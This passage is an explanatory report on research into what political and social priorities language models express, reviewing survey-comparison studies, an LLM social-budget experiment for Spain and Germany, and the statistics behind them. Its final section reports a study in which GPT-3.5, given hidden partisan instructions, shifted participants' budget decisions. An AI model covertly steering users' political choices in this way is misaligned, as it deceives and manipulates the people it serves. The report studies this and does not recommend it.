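The team used multinomial logistic regression, a method that estimates how a characteristic, here the developer's region, changes the odds of belonging to one group rather than another. A coefficient β multiplies those odds by e^β. In the table, American models split evenly between the low-engagement and social justice clusters, three in each. The Chinese and Middle Eastern models split six to two, so their odds of being in the social justice cluster are a third of the American odds. This gives

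β = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.1

The published coefficient for the same comparison is −71.88. The regression also controls for release date and whether a model is open-source, so some difference from −1.1 is normal. But −71.88 would mean odds lower by a factor of about 10³¹, which is absurd when two of the 13 models are in that cluster.

Coefficients like this usually appear when a group is so small that some combination of characteristics predicts its membership perfectly. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, and the software stops at whatever large number it has reached. This could easily happen with the social justice cluster, which has only five models, none of them European. Another sign of it is in the coefficient comparing the balanced progressive and social justice clusters. Reversing the comparison should change only the coefficient's sign, but it is 80.67 in one direction and −122.18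 in the other.

The team ran a second regression with model size in place of open-source status. The only regional coefficient marked as statistically significant is for European models in the low-engagement cluster, which contains no European models.

The counts can be tested without a regression. A chi-squared test on these 34 models gives a probability of about 15% that chance alone would produce a table at least this uneven, though the figure is approximate because several cells are so small. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they claim a link. Even 15% probably overstates the evidence for one, since the test treats every model as independent and many of them are related. All five European models come from Mistral, so any "European" pattern reflects only one company's models. Both Middle Eastern models are from the Falcon family, and one of them gave usable answers less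 than 7% of the time.

The finding of no link with partisan orientation has the same problem. One of its coefficients is 11.08, which would make the odds of being left-leaning rather than centre-right about 65,000 times higher for Chinese and Middle Eastern models than for American ones. The team reports this as not significant. When a coefficient is this large but not significant, the data are too sparse to estimate it, so a real regional difference could go undetected. In the first version, American models were closer to neutral on the polarised topics than Chinese and European ones.

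### What GPT-4o expected American voters to care about

An MIT-led team collected a much larger set of answers for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 573 questions and made 22 versions of each, for example by adding "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They put these to 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity almost every day from July to November 2024 and collected over 16 million responses, according to *Peering inside political AI*, a summary by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

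One question asked for the ten issues most important to voters in 2024. The answers are in the team's public dataset, but none of the paper's four analyses is about them. The closest those analyses come to measuring priorities is a set of questions modelled on exit polls, which survey people who have just voted. For instance, a model predicted what percentage of voters would call crime "the most important factor" in their vote, "an important factor", "a minor factor" or "not a factor at all". Other issues included the economy, immigration, healthcare, climate change and education. The model made separate predictions for all voters and for Trump, Harris and Biden voters. The team kept Biden in the questions even though he left the race in July.

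These answers are a model's estimates of other people's priorities, so they show what it has learned about voters. GPT-4o predicted that crime would be mainly an important or a minor factor for voters overall, and mainly an important or the most important factor for Trump voters. That difference is in the same direction as Pew's 2026 figures, in which far more Republican than Democratic voters call violent crime very important. Cen and colleagues left the comparison with actual exit polls for later work.

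They then used the predictions to work out which voters GPT-4o treated as typical. All voters together are a mixture of each candidate's voters, so the prediction for everyone should be a weighted average of the predictions for the separate groups. With only two candidates,

all voters = b · (Harris voters) + (1 − b) · (Trump voters)

where b is the share of the electorate that supports Harris. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a model expects 10% of Harris voters, 40% of Trump voters and 20% of all voters to call crime the most important factor. Then b has to be two thirds, since two thirds of 10 plus one third of 40 is 20. The model has implicitly assumed that Harris voters outnumber Trump voters by two to one, even if it refuses to predict the election when someone asks directly.

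The same people vote whatever the question is, so a consistent model would always give the same b. GPT-4o's b changed with the subject. Its typical voter looked more like a Harris or Biden voter on education, immigration and climate change, but more like a Trump voter on how well the federal government was working and on opinions of Harris. When the team left Biden out, the typical voter generally looked more like a Harris voter on questions about issues, although MIT CSAIL reports that it looked more like a Trump voter on taxes and inflation.

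This may mean that GPT-4o treated Democrats' priorities on social issues as the norm. If so, it could slant a policy memo about "what voters want" without the model expressing a view of its own. But the calculation is fragile. On whether life will be better for the next generation, GPT-4o predicted that a smaller share of all voters would say "better" than of any of the three groups. An average can't be lower than every number that goes into it, so no value of b fits. Cen and colleagues show results only for the questions where they found a solution, and other models gave different patterns. The Harris tilt is therefore a hypothesis about one model, which the real exit polls could test.

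### Answers that depend on the user and the date

The added identities show how much the answer a particular user gets might differ from the default. When the team asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the importance of healthcare as a political issue and added "I am a Democrat", the answer began with access and affordability. When they added "I am a Republican", it began with reducing the government's role, then moved on to health savings accounts and limits on lawsuits.

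To measure such changes across thousands of answers, Cen and colleagues converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning and calculated the distances between the lists. Of all the identities, GPT-4o's answers changed most when users stated their party. When users gave no identity, its answers were slightly closer to those it gave Republicans than to those it gave Democrats, and closest of all to those it gave people who said they were white.

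A model that ignored the words "I am White" would produce the same closeness as GPT-4o, and the distances reflect wording and tone as well as priorities, so the results don't show that GPT-4o's default user is a white Republican. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed almost the opposite pattern, so GPT-4o's result isn't a general feature of language models.

When the team repeated the question daily, several models' answers shifted abruptly on particular dates, although the models had no internet access and were set to avoid random variation. One shift in GPT-4o's answers, at the start of October, coincided with an update that OpenAI had announced. Shifts on 3 and 24 September had no clear cause, and the 3 September shift affected both Claude and GPT models. The changes were mostly small differences in wording, but they lasted. Measurements of a model's priorities therefore need to include the exact version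 and date, because the same model name may give different answers a month later.

Developers have since replaced the models tested in both studies, so the results only record 2023 and 2024. Newer research on American polling doesn't necessarily update them. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), for example, covers positions on policy questions rather than priorities. Repeating the 43-model survey on current systems would be cheap, but the ratings would probably be fours and fives again. Asking the models to name one problem, or to rank the list, would give researchers answers they could compare with those of American voters.

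## Which countries' priorities models come closest to

Researchers can use American questionnaires to find which Americans a model resembles, but to find whether it resembles Americans more than Indonesians or Poles, they need surveys that put the same questions to people in many countries. They have mostly used the World Values Survey, which has covered politics, religion and morality in seven waves since 1981. Much of the evidence for a Western tilt comes from these comparisons, but nearly all of their questions measure values and issue positions rather than priorities.

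### Opinions that resemble Americans'

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The questions include whether men make better business executives than women and whether employers should favour citizens over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The researchers put the questions to one Anthropic model and used the Jensen-Shannon measure to compare its answers with those of people in different countries. The model's default answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

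Newer models show a similar pattern. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) compared eight models, including GPT-5 and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with people in 66 countries and regions. They used 144 opinion questions from the latest wave of the World Values Survey and measured similarity with the Wasserstein score, on which 1 is a perfect match. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.895 with Chile, but only 0.788 with Myanmar and 0.786 with Egypt. GPT-5 had the highest average across all 66, at 0.862.

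Tao and colleagues (2024) compared the answers of five GPT models with values data from 107 countries and territories. The models' default answers came closest to those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to Wang's (2026) summary in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*.

DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher for the United States than for Egypt, but the order at the top of the list means little. The United States leads Chile by only 0.002, and Slovakia and Mongolia also scored surprisingly well. Some countries score well with almost any moderate set of answers because their people are close to the world average. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing each country with the average of all countries' answers. That average was closer to Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia than DeepSeek-R1 was.

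DeepSeek-R1's answers resemble Americans' answers about as much as the world's average answers do. For most other countries, the world average is a closer match than the model. The model comes unusually close to some developed countries, but its distance from people in places like Egypt, Libya and Myanmar is more striking than its closeness to Americans.

Liu and colleagues had each model write out a percentage for every option. When the prompt names no country, those percentages could be the model's own leanings or its estimate of how people in general would answer. If they are estimates, the scores suggest that the models expect people to think somewhat like Americans, not that the models think that way themselves.

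English training text can't be the only cause of models' tilt toward certain countries' priorities, though many researchers blame it. *Unintended Impacts* makes this point using the same questions as Durmus and colleagues.

*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) compares nine open models before and after post-training. All nine agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans before post-training, and more with Americans afterward. Agreement with Americans also rose relative to agreement with people in China and Jordan, but changed little relative to agreement with people in Germany, Australia and Brazil.

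The base models had already been trained on the English text, so post-training must have contributed to the change. Part of the change may be a statistical effect. Durmus and colleagues note that base models spread probability more evenly over the options than post-trained ones do, and an even spread tends to match any country whose people are divided.

The developer's country seems to matter less than one might expect. Averaging the scores that Liu and colleagues publish for English prompts gives their three Chinese models a score of 0.813 for closeness to China and their four American models a score of 0.814. All eight models came closer to Germany than to China. These scores are clearer evidence than the sparse regional counts in the 43-model study, and they fit with the similar social budgets that an American and a Chinese model produced.

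### Wealth, language or region?

"WEIRD" combines five characteristics, and a model could resemble WEIRD countries because of any one of them. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, measured each characteristic separately. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, the Chinese model Qwen and BLOOM, a model whose training text covers 46 languages. For each model, they ranked countries by how closely people's answers matched the model's, using the Jensen-Shannon measure, and compared that ranking with rankings by schooling, industry, income and political rights. For the fifth characteristic, they classified countries as Western or non-Western.

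The researchers used Kendall's tau to compare countries' ranking by wealth with their ranking by how well they match the model. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of country pairs in which the richer country matches the model better, minus the share in which the poorer country does. It is 0 if the two kinds of pair are equally common and 1 if the richer country always matches better.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
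|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Educated | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Industrialised | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Rich | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Democratic | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

These figures are modest. GPT-3.5's 0.42 means that the more democratic country in a pair is the better match about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For income, the rate is between 58% and 59%.

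Being Western probably matters more than the table suggests. All Western countries tie on that variable, and the version of tau that Zhou and colleagues use lowers the score for ties. If half the countries were Western and GPT-3.5's priorities were closer to all of theirs than to any other country's, tau would still reach only about 0.71. GPT-3.5's 0.28 is 39% of that maximum, and the percentage would be higher if fewer than half were Western. Region and democracy therefore predict the match about equally well, and their effects are hard to separate in this study because most Western countries are democracies.

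The overall WEIRD score is harder to interpret because it averages the five characteristics, so a place can score highly without being Western. Japan scores 0.67, well above Serbia's 0.39. A country that ranked top for education, industry and income, and bottom for the other two, would score 0.6 before the final rescaling. This helps explain why Singapore and the Chinese territory of Macau appear beside Germany and the Netherlands in a list of WEIRD countries that agree with GPT-3.5.

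They appear there because of a question about how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives in the respondent's neighbourhood. GPT-3.5 answered "not at all", as did 77% of Singaporeans but only 23% of Kenyans. A language model has no neighbourhood to judge from, so GPT-3.5's agreement with Singaporeans isn't evidence of a shared value, let alone a shared priority.

Researchers also disagree about which countries are Western. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* counts Brazil as Western, while Zhou and colleagues exclude Chile and Argentina. Depending on the definition, DeepSeek-R1's closeness to Chile's priorities could be evidence for or against a Western tilt.

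Language explains some of the pattern. Liu and colleagues suggest that the abundance of English and Spanish text online brings models closer to the United States, Canada and Chile. BLOOM, which covers many languages, has the lowest figure for "Western" in the table. But BLOOM also differs from the GPT models in many other ways, and the explanation doesn't account for why Slovakia and Mongolia score well. DeepSeek-R1 also handles Chinese well, yet its priorities don't resemble those of people in China.

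Some of the models' tilt toward certain countries comes from positions that many people would want a model to hold. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders and 23% of people in Tajikistan. It would have to give a less absolute answer to match the world average.

Differences in wealth make it hard to infer models' priorities from these findings. Gallup found that people's priorities differ widely between rich and poor countries, yet national income hardly predicts whose opinions a model shares. A model could share a rich democracy's opinions about marriage, immigration and the police and still put the economy first, as most of the world does.

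### The few questions about priorities

The World Values Survey includes questions that make respondents choose between priorities. It lists four national goals (maintaining order, giving people more say in government decisions, fighting rising prices and protecting freedom of speech) and asks which is most important and which comes second, so respondents can't answer that all four are very important. Political scientists use the answers to separate "materialists", who choose order and prices, from "post-materialists", who choose a say in government and free speech.

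Zhou and colleagues included these questions but don't report a separate result for them. Of the 248 items they list, excluding questions about the respondent's own background, six are on post-materialism. Even if a model's match with a country on those six fell from perfect to zero, its average over all 248 would drop by only about 0.02, so a model could choose entirely different goals from Americans and still match the United States most closely.

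The cultural map that political scientists draw from the World Values Survey has a similar problem. It combines answers to ten questions, of which one is the choice among the four goals and the others cover topics such as trust, happiness, religion and abortion. A model's place on the map therefore can't show which goal it chose.

In its Global Attitudes surveys, Pew asks people how big a problem something is for their country, or how serious a threat. These questions measure importance, but people rate each problem separately, so the answers have the same weakness as the ratings in the 43-model study. Durmus and colleagues average their results over all the questions, so their list of closest countries can't show whether the model shares Americans' worries. None of these large studies ranks countries by priority questions alone, but Durmus and colleagues have released their dataset, so a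 researcher could repeat the comparison using only the problem and threat questions.

Durmus and colleagues report the answers to one priority question, the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, on which their model's answers concentrated on one option. Of the United States, Turkey and Russia, the model is closest to the United States, but its answers hardly reflect an American priority. They differ from Americans' answers by about 40 points, while Americans and Turks differ by only seven or eight.

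An earlier experiment, which Wang cites, used another World Values Survey question about priorities, which asks whether protecting the environment or economic growth should come first. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the age, sex, education and other characteristics of real respondents from six countries and had it answer as each person. They measured agreement between its answers and the respondents' with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.24 in the United States, 0.02 in Japan and 0.01 in South Africa, although the South African prompts were in English.

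Those figures measure how well GPT-3.5 predicted people's priorities, not what its own priorities are. But the American answers show that a left-leaning result on parties doesn't necessarily mean greener priorities. When the researchers limited the comparison to people who chose one of the two goals, the simulated Americans chose the environment about six percentage points less often than the real ones. On a separate question about voting, they chose the Democrats about 16 points more often.

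### Asking in another language

Durmus and colleagues found that translating questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish did not bring their model's answers closer to the opinions of people who speak those languages. The model translated the questions itself, and native speakers checked the translations. Even in Russian, its answers stayed closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

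In Turkey, 57% of people said that the government should be able to prevent statements that call for violent protest. When the question was asked in Turkish, the model's answer favored free speech, but when the model was asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, it chose government control.

Liu and colleagues had more success with prompts in the local language, which improved the match in over 82% of 240 combinations of model, country and prompting method. They tested eight languages in ten countries, using the World Values Survey's own translations of the questions. The table shows the average for all eight models in the two countries with the fullest results.

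| Prompt | Match with China | Match with Germany |
|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 0.812 | 0.841 |
| Local language, no country named | 0.837 | 0.861 |
| English, answering as someone from the country | 0.836 | 0.861 |
| Local language, answering as someone from the country | 0.859 | 0.877 |

Prompting models in a country's language improved their match with that country about as much as naming the country did, and doing both improved it more. There were exceptions. For example, GPT-5's match with Germany fell from 0.883 to 0.880 when it was prompted in German.

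These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones. Liu and colleagues asked whether a model moved closer to the country, while Durmus and colleagues asked whether that country became the closest. A model can move toward China and still be nearer to the United States. The average match with China for prompts in Chinese, 0.837, is slightly below the match with Germany for prompts in English. The studies also used different models, translations and ways of collecting answers, any of which could account for some of the difference.

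Both studies are about opinions in general. Neither shows whether a model names a different "most important problem" in Chinese than in English, which would be simple to test.

### Naming the country

Persona prompts have a stronger effect, but they can make a model exaggerate a country's views. When Durmus and colleagues asked how someone from a particular country would respond, the model's answers generally became most similar to that country's. But on a question about sex between unmarried adults, the prompt replaced the model's liberal default with a stereotype of Russia as a conservative country. By default, the model answered "morally unacceptable" only 0.8% of the time, compared with about 31% for both Russians and Americans. Asked how a Russian would answer, it chose "morally unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "morally acceptable" only 0.5% of the time, though 42.1% of Russians chose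 "morally acceptable".

Wang used the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries, to investigate how much of a persona's effect comes from the country's name. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, answered 42 questions in the role of 685 real respondents from each country. The questions cover topics such as trust in the police, immigration and life satisfaction, so they measure attitudes and circumstances rather than priorities. Almost all the countries are European, so the study tests whether a model can distinguish between nationalities such as Finns and Bulgarians, not whether it leans toward the West.

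For each question, Wang averaged the simulated answers by country and correlated the 30 averages with the real ones. The main results, from Qwen, are striking:

- With only a person's age and gender, the median correlation was −0.03, so the model couldn't tell the countries apart.
- Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52.
- The name alone, with no personal details, also gave 0.52.
- A full profile of 20 characteristics, including the country, gave 0.44.

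Giving respondents the wrong country made the match worse than giving them no country, so the model was using the country's name. But its correlation of 0.52 was slightly lower than the 0.55 Wang got without a language model, by predicting each country's answers from the average of its neighbours. That average also predicted the actual level of the answers much better, with a typical error of 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for the model with full profiles.

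The model ranked the countries backwards on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was lowest, at −0.82, for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish. On ten of the 11, the numbers on the answer scale ran against the direction of the question, and the prompt didn't explain what the numbers meant. When Wang described the two ends of the scale in words, the reversal largely disappeared. The same mistake could easily spoil a comparison of priorities, because some surveys use 1 for "very important" and others use it for "not at all important".

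Personas did almost nothing to distinguish people within a country, although the simulated Finns somewhat resembled real Finns as a group. The typical correlation between a simulated person's answers and the real person's never rose above 0.03 in the main tests, while a simple statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21.

*SocioBench* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that models did slightly better with individuals. The benchmark draws on the International Social Survey Programme, a set of surveys on ten subjects, including the environment, inequality and the role of government. Models read a detailed profile of a real respondent and tried to choose that person's answer to each question. They were generally right 30 to 40% of the time (38.5% for GPT-4o), compared with 22% for random guessing.

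On religion and inequality, the models were less accurate for African respondents than for Europeans, North Americans and Oceanians. This fits the idea that models are best informed about Western populations, though "African" may be too broad a label. The only African country in the benchmark's citizenship survey is South Africa, with 15 of the 500 sampled respondents. Accuracy measures a model's knowledge of a population, so a low score for Africans doesn't show that the model's default priorities are far from theirs.

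Wang suggests that models reproduce what people say publicly about a country better than what its residents report about themselves. The models reproduced trust in the police and parliament well, but did poorly on income, health and feeling safe after dark. If that is right, persona prompts might do fairly well on national priorities, since newspapers often report them. But they could still miss what residents say, as two of Doudkin's three models did with Germans' concern about immigration.

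## How four models divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany

In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. Unlike most World Values Survey questions, this task makes a model choose between problems, because money spent on pensions can't also pay for housing. It therefore measures priorities rather than positions. However, a budget share is only a rough guide to importance, since some serious problems cost little to fix.

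In April 2026 the researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The system prompt was "You are a public policy expert", so the results aren't quite the models' default answers. The main prompt gave the size of the budget, described the country's main challenges and listed twelve spending areas, divided into 72 sub-categories. The model had to give each sub-category a percentage and a short justification, and the percentages had to add up to 100. Each model did this six times per country, for a total of 48 budgets.

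The researchers compared these budgets with approximate figures for real European social spending. On average, the models gave pensions and older people 15.3% of the Spanish budget and 14.1% of the German one, while the real share is 40 to 45%. Housing got 8.7% in Spain and 8.2% in Germany, compared with about 2% in reality. Employment got 11.2%, about twice the real 5.5%, and health got 18.6%, about nine points below its real share.

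The averages hide large differences between models. In Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6%, DeepSeek 16.4% and GPT-4o 7.9%, which leaves Grok at about 11%. Shares could also vary widely between runs of the same model, so a single run could have been misleading. DeepSeek's share for health in Spain ranged from 7 to 24%, although Claude's six pension shares there were all between 24 and 26%.

### One Chinese model and three American ones

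Claude and DeepSeek were the most similar pair of models. Their average shares across the sub-categories correlated at 0.99 in Spain and 0.97 in Germany, while GPT-4o and Claude correlated at only 0.80 in Spain. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán conclude that a model's country of origin doesn't predict how it divides a budget. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' scores, in which the developer's country had a small effect on opinions, but a single Chinese model can't represent the rest.

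Two budgets with a correlation of 0.99 can still differ noticeably. Claude gave pensions nine points more than DeepSeek did. The correlation shows that both models funded the same sub-categories generously, and a few very large items can produce most of that agreement.

The researchers had predicted that Western models would spend more on gender equality than DeepSeek. DeepSeek did spend less, but the researchers report statistical tests for only eleven of the twelve areas, leaving out gender equality. The high overall correlation can't confirm or refute the prediction, because differences in one small area would hardly change it.

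The researchers also examined whether the models adapted their budgets to each country. GPT-4o and DeepSeek produced very similar budgets for both. Claude gave more to pensions than to health in Spain and the reverse in Germany. The researchers consider this a sensible response to the Spanish prompt, which mentioned an ageing population and underfunded long-term care, but the German prompt mentioned ageing too. They describe Claude as the only model that adapted appreciably, yet Grok's pension share rose from about 11% in Spain to about 15% in Germany, while Claude's fell by six points.

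### Public debate or the wording of the task?

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán argue that the models reflect public debate rather than actual government spending. Pensions and health care take up so much of a real budget because of commitments that governments made decades ago, but people talk more about housing and youth unemployment. They attribute the pattern to the training data, although it is disputed whether a model's priorities come from its training text or from post-training, and all four models had undergone both.

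Models that spent heavily on housing may simply have been responding to the prompt, which described a housing crisis and youth unemployment of about 28% in Spain, and a housing shortage in large German cities. The prompt can't explain the low pension shares, since it also mentioned ageing in both countries. Repeating the experiment without the description of each country's challenges would show how much that description affected the budgets.

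Another problem with the comparison to real spending is that the twelve areas include education, justice and the environment, which the reference figures leave out. Spain's real social budget of about $390 billion doesn't cover schools or courts, but the models had to fund them from the same sum. Pensions would therefore have received a smaller share even if a model had kept the present balance between pensions and health.

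The comparison is fairer when limited to the five areas that have a figure on both sides. The last two columns below rescale those five to total 100%, using the midpoint of each reference range.

| Area | Models' average | Reference | Models, five areas only | Reference, five areas only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 15.3% | 40–45% | 26% | 49% |
| Health | 18.6% | 25–30% | 31% | 32% |
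| Employment | 11.2% | 5–6% | 19% | 6% |
| Housing | 8.7% | 1–3% | 15% | 2% |
| Children and family | 5.9% | 8–10% | 10% | 10% |

The apparent cuts to health and family spending disappear. Pensions still get only about half their real share, and the extra money for housing and employment looks larger than before. So the models did favour housing and employment over pensions, but they appeared to neglect health only in the comparison that used the longer list of areas.

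These calculations are rough because they use a general European pattern as the reference rather than either country's accounts. The paper puts Spanish pensions at 12.6% of GDP and all Spanish social spending at about 26%, which would make pensions 48% of social spending.

The number of sub-categories may also affect how the models divide the money. The list has seven for housing and five for pensions and older people, so a model that split its budget equally among all 72 would spend 9.7% on housing and 6.9% on pensions. The models' average is slightly below this equal share for housing and more than double it for pensions. GPT-4o, which spread its money most evenly, gave pensions 7.9%. Some of the apparent excess spending on housing could therefore come from how finely the researchers divided it. They could check by merging the seven housing items into one and asking the models again.

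### Test results that are too large

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán used the Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether the models really differed. The test ranks all the allocations for an area by size and produces a statistic, H, that is high when some models' allocations cluster near the top and others' near the bottom. H can't exceed the number of observations minus one, which is 23 for each country because four models with six runs each produced 24 budgets. Five of the eleven published values for Spain are above this limit, including 49.5 for justice, and so is one of the values for Germany.

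The researchers must have entered the sub-categories as separate observations, as their follow-up comparisons also show. The Mann-Whitney test counts the pairs of observations in which one model's figure is higher than the other's, and two sets of six runs form only 36 pairs. The published counts for pensions, 555 and 628, are possible only if each model contributed 30 observations (five sub-categories times six runs).

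The published significance levels aren't reliable because they were calculated as if the sub-categories within one reply were independent. A model that spends more on one sub-category has less for the others, so this makes the sample look several times bigger than it is. At least one conclusion is also backwards. The text states that Claude spent more than GPT-4o on justice in Spain, but Claude averaged 0.3% per sub-category and GPT-4o averaged 0.4%.

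The biggest difference between the models doesn't depend on these tests. Each of Claude's six runs for Spain gave pensions a larger share than any of DeepSeek's six, which gave them 12 to 20%. If the two models had the same tendencies, their two sets of six shares would not overlap only about once in 460 attempts.

### What Spaniards and Germans worry about

Comparing the models' budgets with real spending can't show whether the models share Spaniards' priorities, because real spending isn't the same as what the public wants. Spain's state polling institute, the CIS, asks people every month to name the country's main problems, and they can name more than one. In April 2026, when the researchers ran their experiment, 41.3% named housing, 24.9% the economic crisis and 19.2% the quality of jobs, according to the CIS's *Housing remains the main problem for 41.3% of Spaniards* (2026).

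Housing first topped the list in December 2024, with 22.3%. Infobae's *La preocupación por la vivienda sube 18 puntos y marca récord* (2026) reports that it jumped 18 points in a month to 55.7% in October 2026. Bailiffs had evicted an 87-year-old woman from the Madrid home she had rented for seventy years, and she died two weeks later. The figure reached 59.5% in November, during an election campaign, according to Infobae's *La preocupación por la vivienda marca nuevo récord* (2026). GPT-4o came out before housing first topped the list, which is another reason to suspect that the prompt influenced its housing budget.

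Pensions weren't among the ten most common answers in September or October. Europa Press' *La vivienda repite como primer problema en el CIS* points out that a Socialist sociologist heads the CIS, but other polling also shows concern about housing. More in Common (2026), a research organisation, found that four in ten Spaniards call the housing situation a "social emergency" and another five in ten call it a serious problem.

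Germans have different worries. The Politbarometer, a regular national poll, found in April 2026 that 25% named prices and wages as a main problem, 21% the economy, 8% health care and 7% pensions, according to Table.Media. Housing wasn't among the ten problems listed. Around the 2025 election, the three most common answers were the economy, migration and international conflicts, according to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Wahlmotive bei der Bundestagswahl 2025*.

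Spaniards name housing as a concern far more often than Germans do, but the models gave it nearly the same share of the social budget in both countries. This fits poorly with the idea that models mirror public debate. The models may be reflecting a general European discussion rather than each country's own, or they may be responding to the prompts, both of which mentioned housing.

### Closer to the budget than to the public

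Four areas allow a rough comparison between the models, real spending and Spanish public concern. The table rescales the figures for these areas to add up to 100%. The public concern figures come from the CIS's September list, where housing had 37.5%, job quality and unemployment together had 25.2%, and health had 11.1%. Pensions ranked below the tenth problem, which had 8%, so they had at most 8%. The last column gives the total variation distance, which is 0 for a perfect match.

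| | Pensions | Health | Employment | Housing | Distance from models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models' average | 28 | 35 | 21 | 16 | |
| Same amount for every sub-category | 17 | 37 | 23 | 23 | 0.12 |
| Reference budget | 55 | 35 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Problems named by Spaniards | 10 or less | 14 | 31 | 46 | 0.40 or more |

The models gave more to housing and jobs and less to pensions than Spain actually spends, which brought the budget closer to public concerns. But their allocations were still closer to the existing budget than to what Spaniards worry about. Their ranking of the four areas was also closer to the budget's, with housing last in both but first among the public's concerns. The models' allocations were closest of all to an equal split across the listed areas, which suggests that the format had a large influence.

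But people who name a problem don't necessarily want to spend more on it. As Wlezien's account of the "most important problem" would predict, pensions can matter a great deal to people who don't name them as a problem, if the payments arrive every month. Concern about pensions is easy to find when pollsters mention them. In a survey of 1,127 Spaniards by Funcas (2026), an economic research foundation, 68% agreed that paying for pensions would soon become a major problem for the economy, but there was little support for possible reforms. In Germany, the government planned to end a scheme that lets people with 45 years of contributions retire early on a full pension, and Forschungsgruppe Wahlen's *Politbarometer Fragetexte August 2026* (2026) includes a question on whether ending it is right.

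Housing has the opposite problem, because many of the measures people want don't involve a bigger social budget. In a CIS survey of 6,019 people, 87% were worried about housing and 76% wanted the state to intervene in the market as much as necessary. But the most popular measure, supported by 95.4%, was a lower tax on buying a first home, and 84.3% wanted more land released for building, according to Infobae's *Ha salido el CIS* (2026). The gap between concern and spending is even wider for immigration, which was the second most common answer in October, at 20.9%. The models gave migration and integration only 2.1% of the Spanish budget, though some of the people who named immigration would probably want that figure lower.

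Survey questions about spending are closer to the models' task, although they measure views on each area separately rather than a choice between areas. El Cronista's *Nueve de cada diez españoles cree que se comete mucho o bastante* reports that in an earlier CIS survey on taxes, 80.1% said housing policy gets too little money and 13.7% said unemployment protection gets too much. In Funcas' *Malestar en tiempos de crecimiento* (2025), 46% of Spaniards were willing to pay quite a lot more tax for health, 40% for education and 33% for the care of older people. The models' large share for housing fits these answers reasonably well, but their small share for pensions and older people does not, since a third of the public would accept higher taxes for the care of older people. The direct test would be to ask a sample of Spaniards or Germans to divide the money among the same twelve areas, but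 nobody seems to have done this.

### Young and old

If a Spanish government adopted the models' average budget, pensions and older people would get about $60 billion of the $390 billion, instead of about $166 billion at the middle of the reference range. Older people would also lose from the lower share for health care, which they use more than the young do. Most of the gains would go to education, employment and housing, which mainly help children and adults of working age. Pensioners would get about $69 billion more under Claude's budget than under GPT-4o's.

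An allocation that favours younger people doesn't show that the models share younger people's priorities. Young Spaniards do feel the housing problem more. When the CIS asked in January 2026 which problems affected people personally, the economy came first overall, but housing came first among younger respondents (*CIS's 42.6% of Spaniards consider housing to be the country's main problem*, 2026). In Catalonia, 44% of people aged 25 to 34 named housing as the region's most important problem, compared with 31% of all adults, according to Ebre Digital. But housing came first there in every age group, and among supporters of every party except the radical-right parties Vox and Aliança Catalana, whose supporters put immigration first. A model's emphasis on housing is therefore weak evidence of which age group it resembles, and only rules out a resemblance to supporters of those two parties.

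Older people may object to this less than their interests would suggest. Funcas (2026) reports that 70% of the Spaniards who expected pension costs to become a major economic problem said the young would suffer most from it, and most pensioners in that group agreed. This doesn't mean that pensioners would accept a cut.

### Discussing a budget with a biased model

A model's budget could affect people who never used the model if officials or voters rely on it to work out their own budgets. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots influence such decisions with 299 Americans, about half of them Democrats and half Republicans. Each participant played a city mayor and divided the remaining funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They showed the result to a chatbot, discussed it over three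 to twenty messages, and then made a final allocation.

The chatbot was always GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made it liberal for some participants and conservative for others, while a control group got a neutral version. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, for people who talked to a chatbot whose politics opposed their own.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
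|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative model | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with a liberal model | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

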